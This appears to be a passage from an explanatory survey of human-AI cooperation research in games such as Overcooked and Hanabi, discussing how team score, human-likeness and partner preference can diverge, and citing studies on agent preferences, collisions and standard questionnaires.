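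The uniformity across runs is less surprising because they all came from the same model, which was not given a particular player to imitate. The lack of teamwork is a more serious fault, since even a single typical player would cooperate with the team. However, the agent was only a proof of concept, and the researchers chose the tasks themselves, so different tasks might have revealed other differences or hidden some of these.

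### Score, human-likeness and the partner's opinion

Researchers who let a model play with people can measure the pair's score, how closely the model's behaviour resembles a person's, and what its partner thinks of it. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

People can prefer one agent to another even when both earn similar scores. In Strouse and colleagues' experiment, people clearly preferred the agent trained with a human model to the one trained in a population, although they made about as many deliveries with each. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred agents that followed fixed rules to agents that had learned by trial and error, although the two kinds had similar scores.

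The score may also fail to measure what the partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra steps, so agents trained to maximise the score learn to make only onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts making tomato soup, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoils it. Training with varied partners did not prepare the agent for this, because they had all learned to pursue the same score.

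A good score also may not show how much the person had to adapt. A pair may deliver plenty of soup because the person has learned to keep out of the way of an agent that always takes the same route. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) therefore counts collisions per delivery as well as points.

Seeming human is also a separate matter. In another Hanabi study that Fukushima and colleagues cite, 41% of people thought their partner was human when they played with an agent designed to hint at more than it literally said, compared with 24% for a simpler agent. This may matter to someone who wants a realistic practice opponent, but it may not matter to someone who wants help in the kitchen.

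Researchers often measure a partner's opinion with a few questions written for a single experiment, which makes results hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops standard questionnaires using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent that had learned by trial and error.
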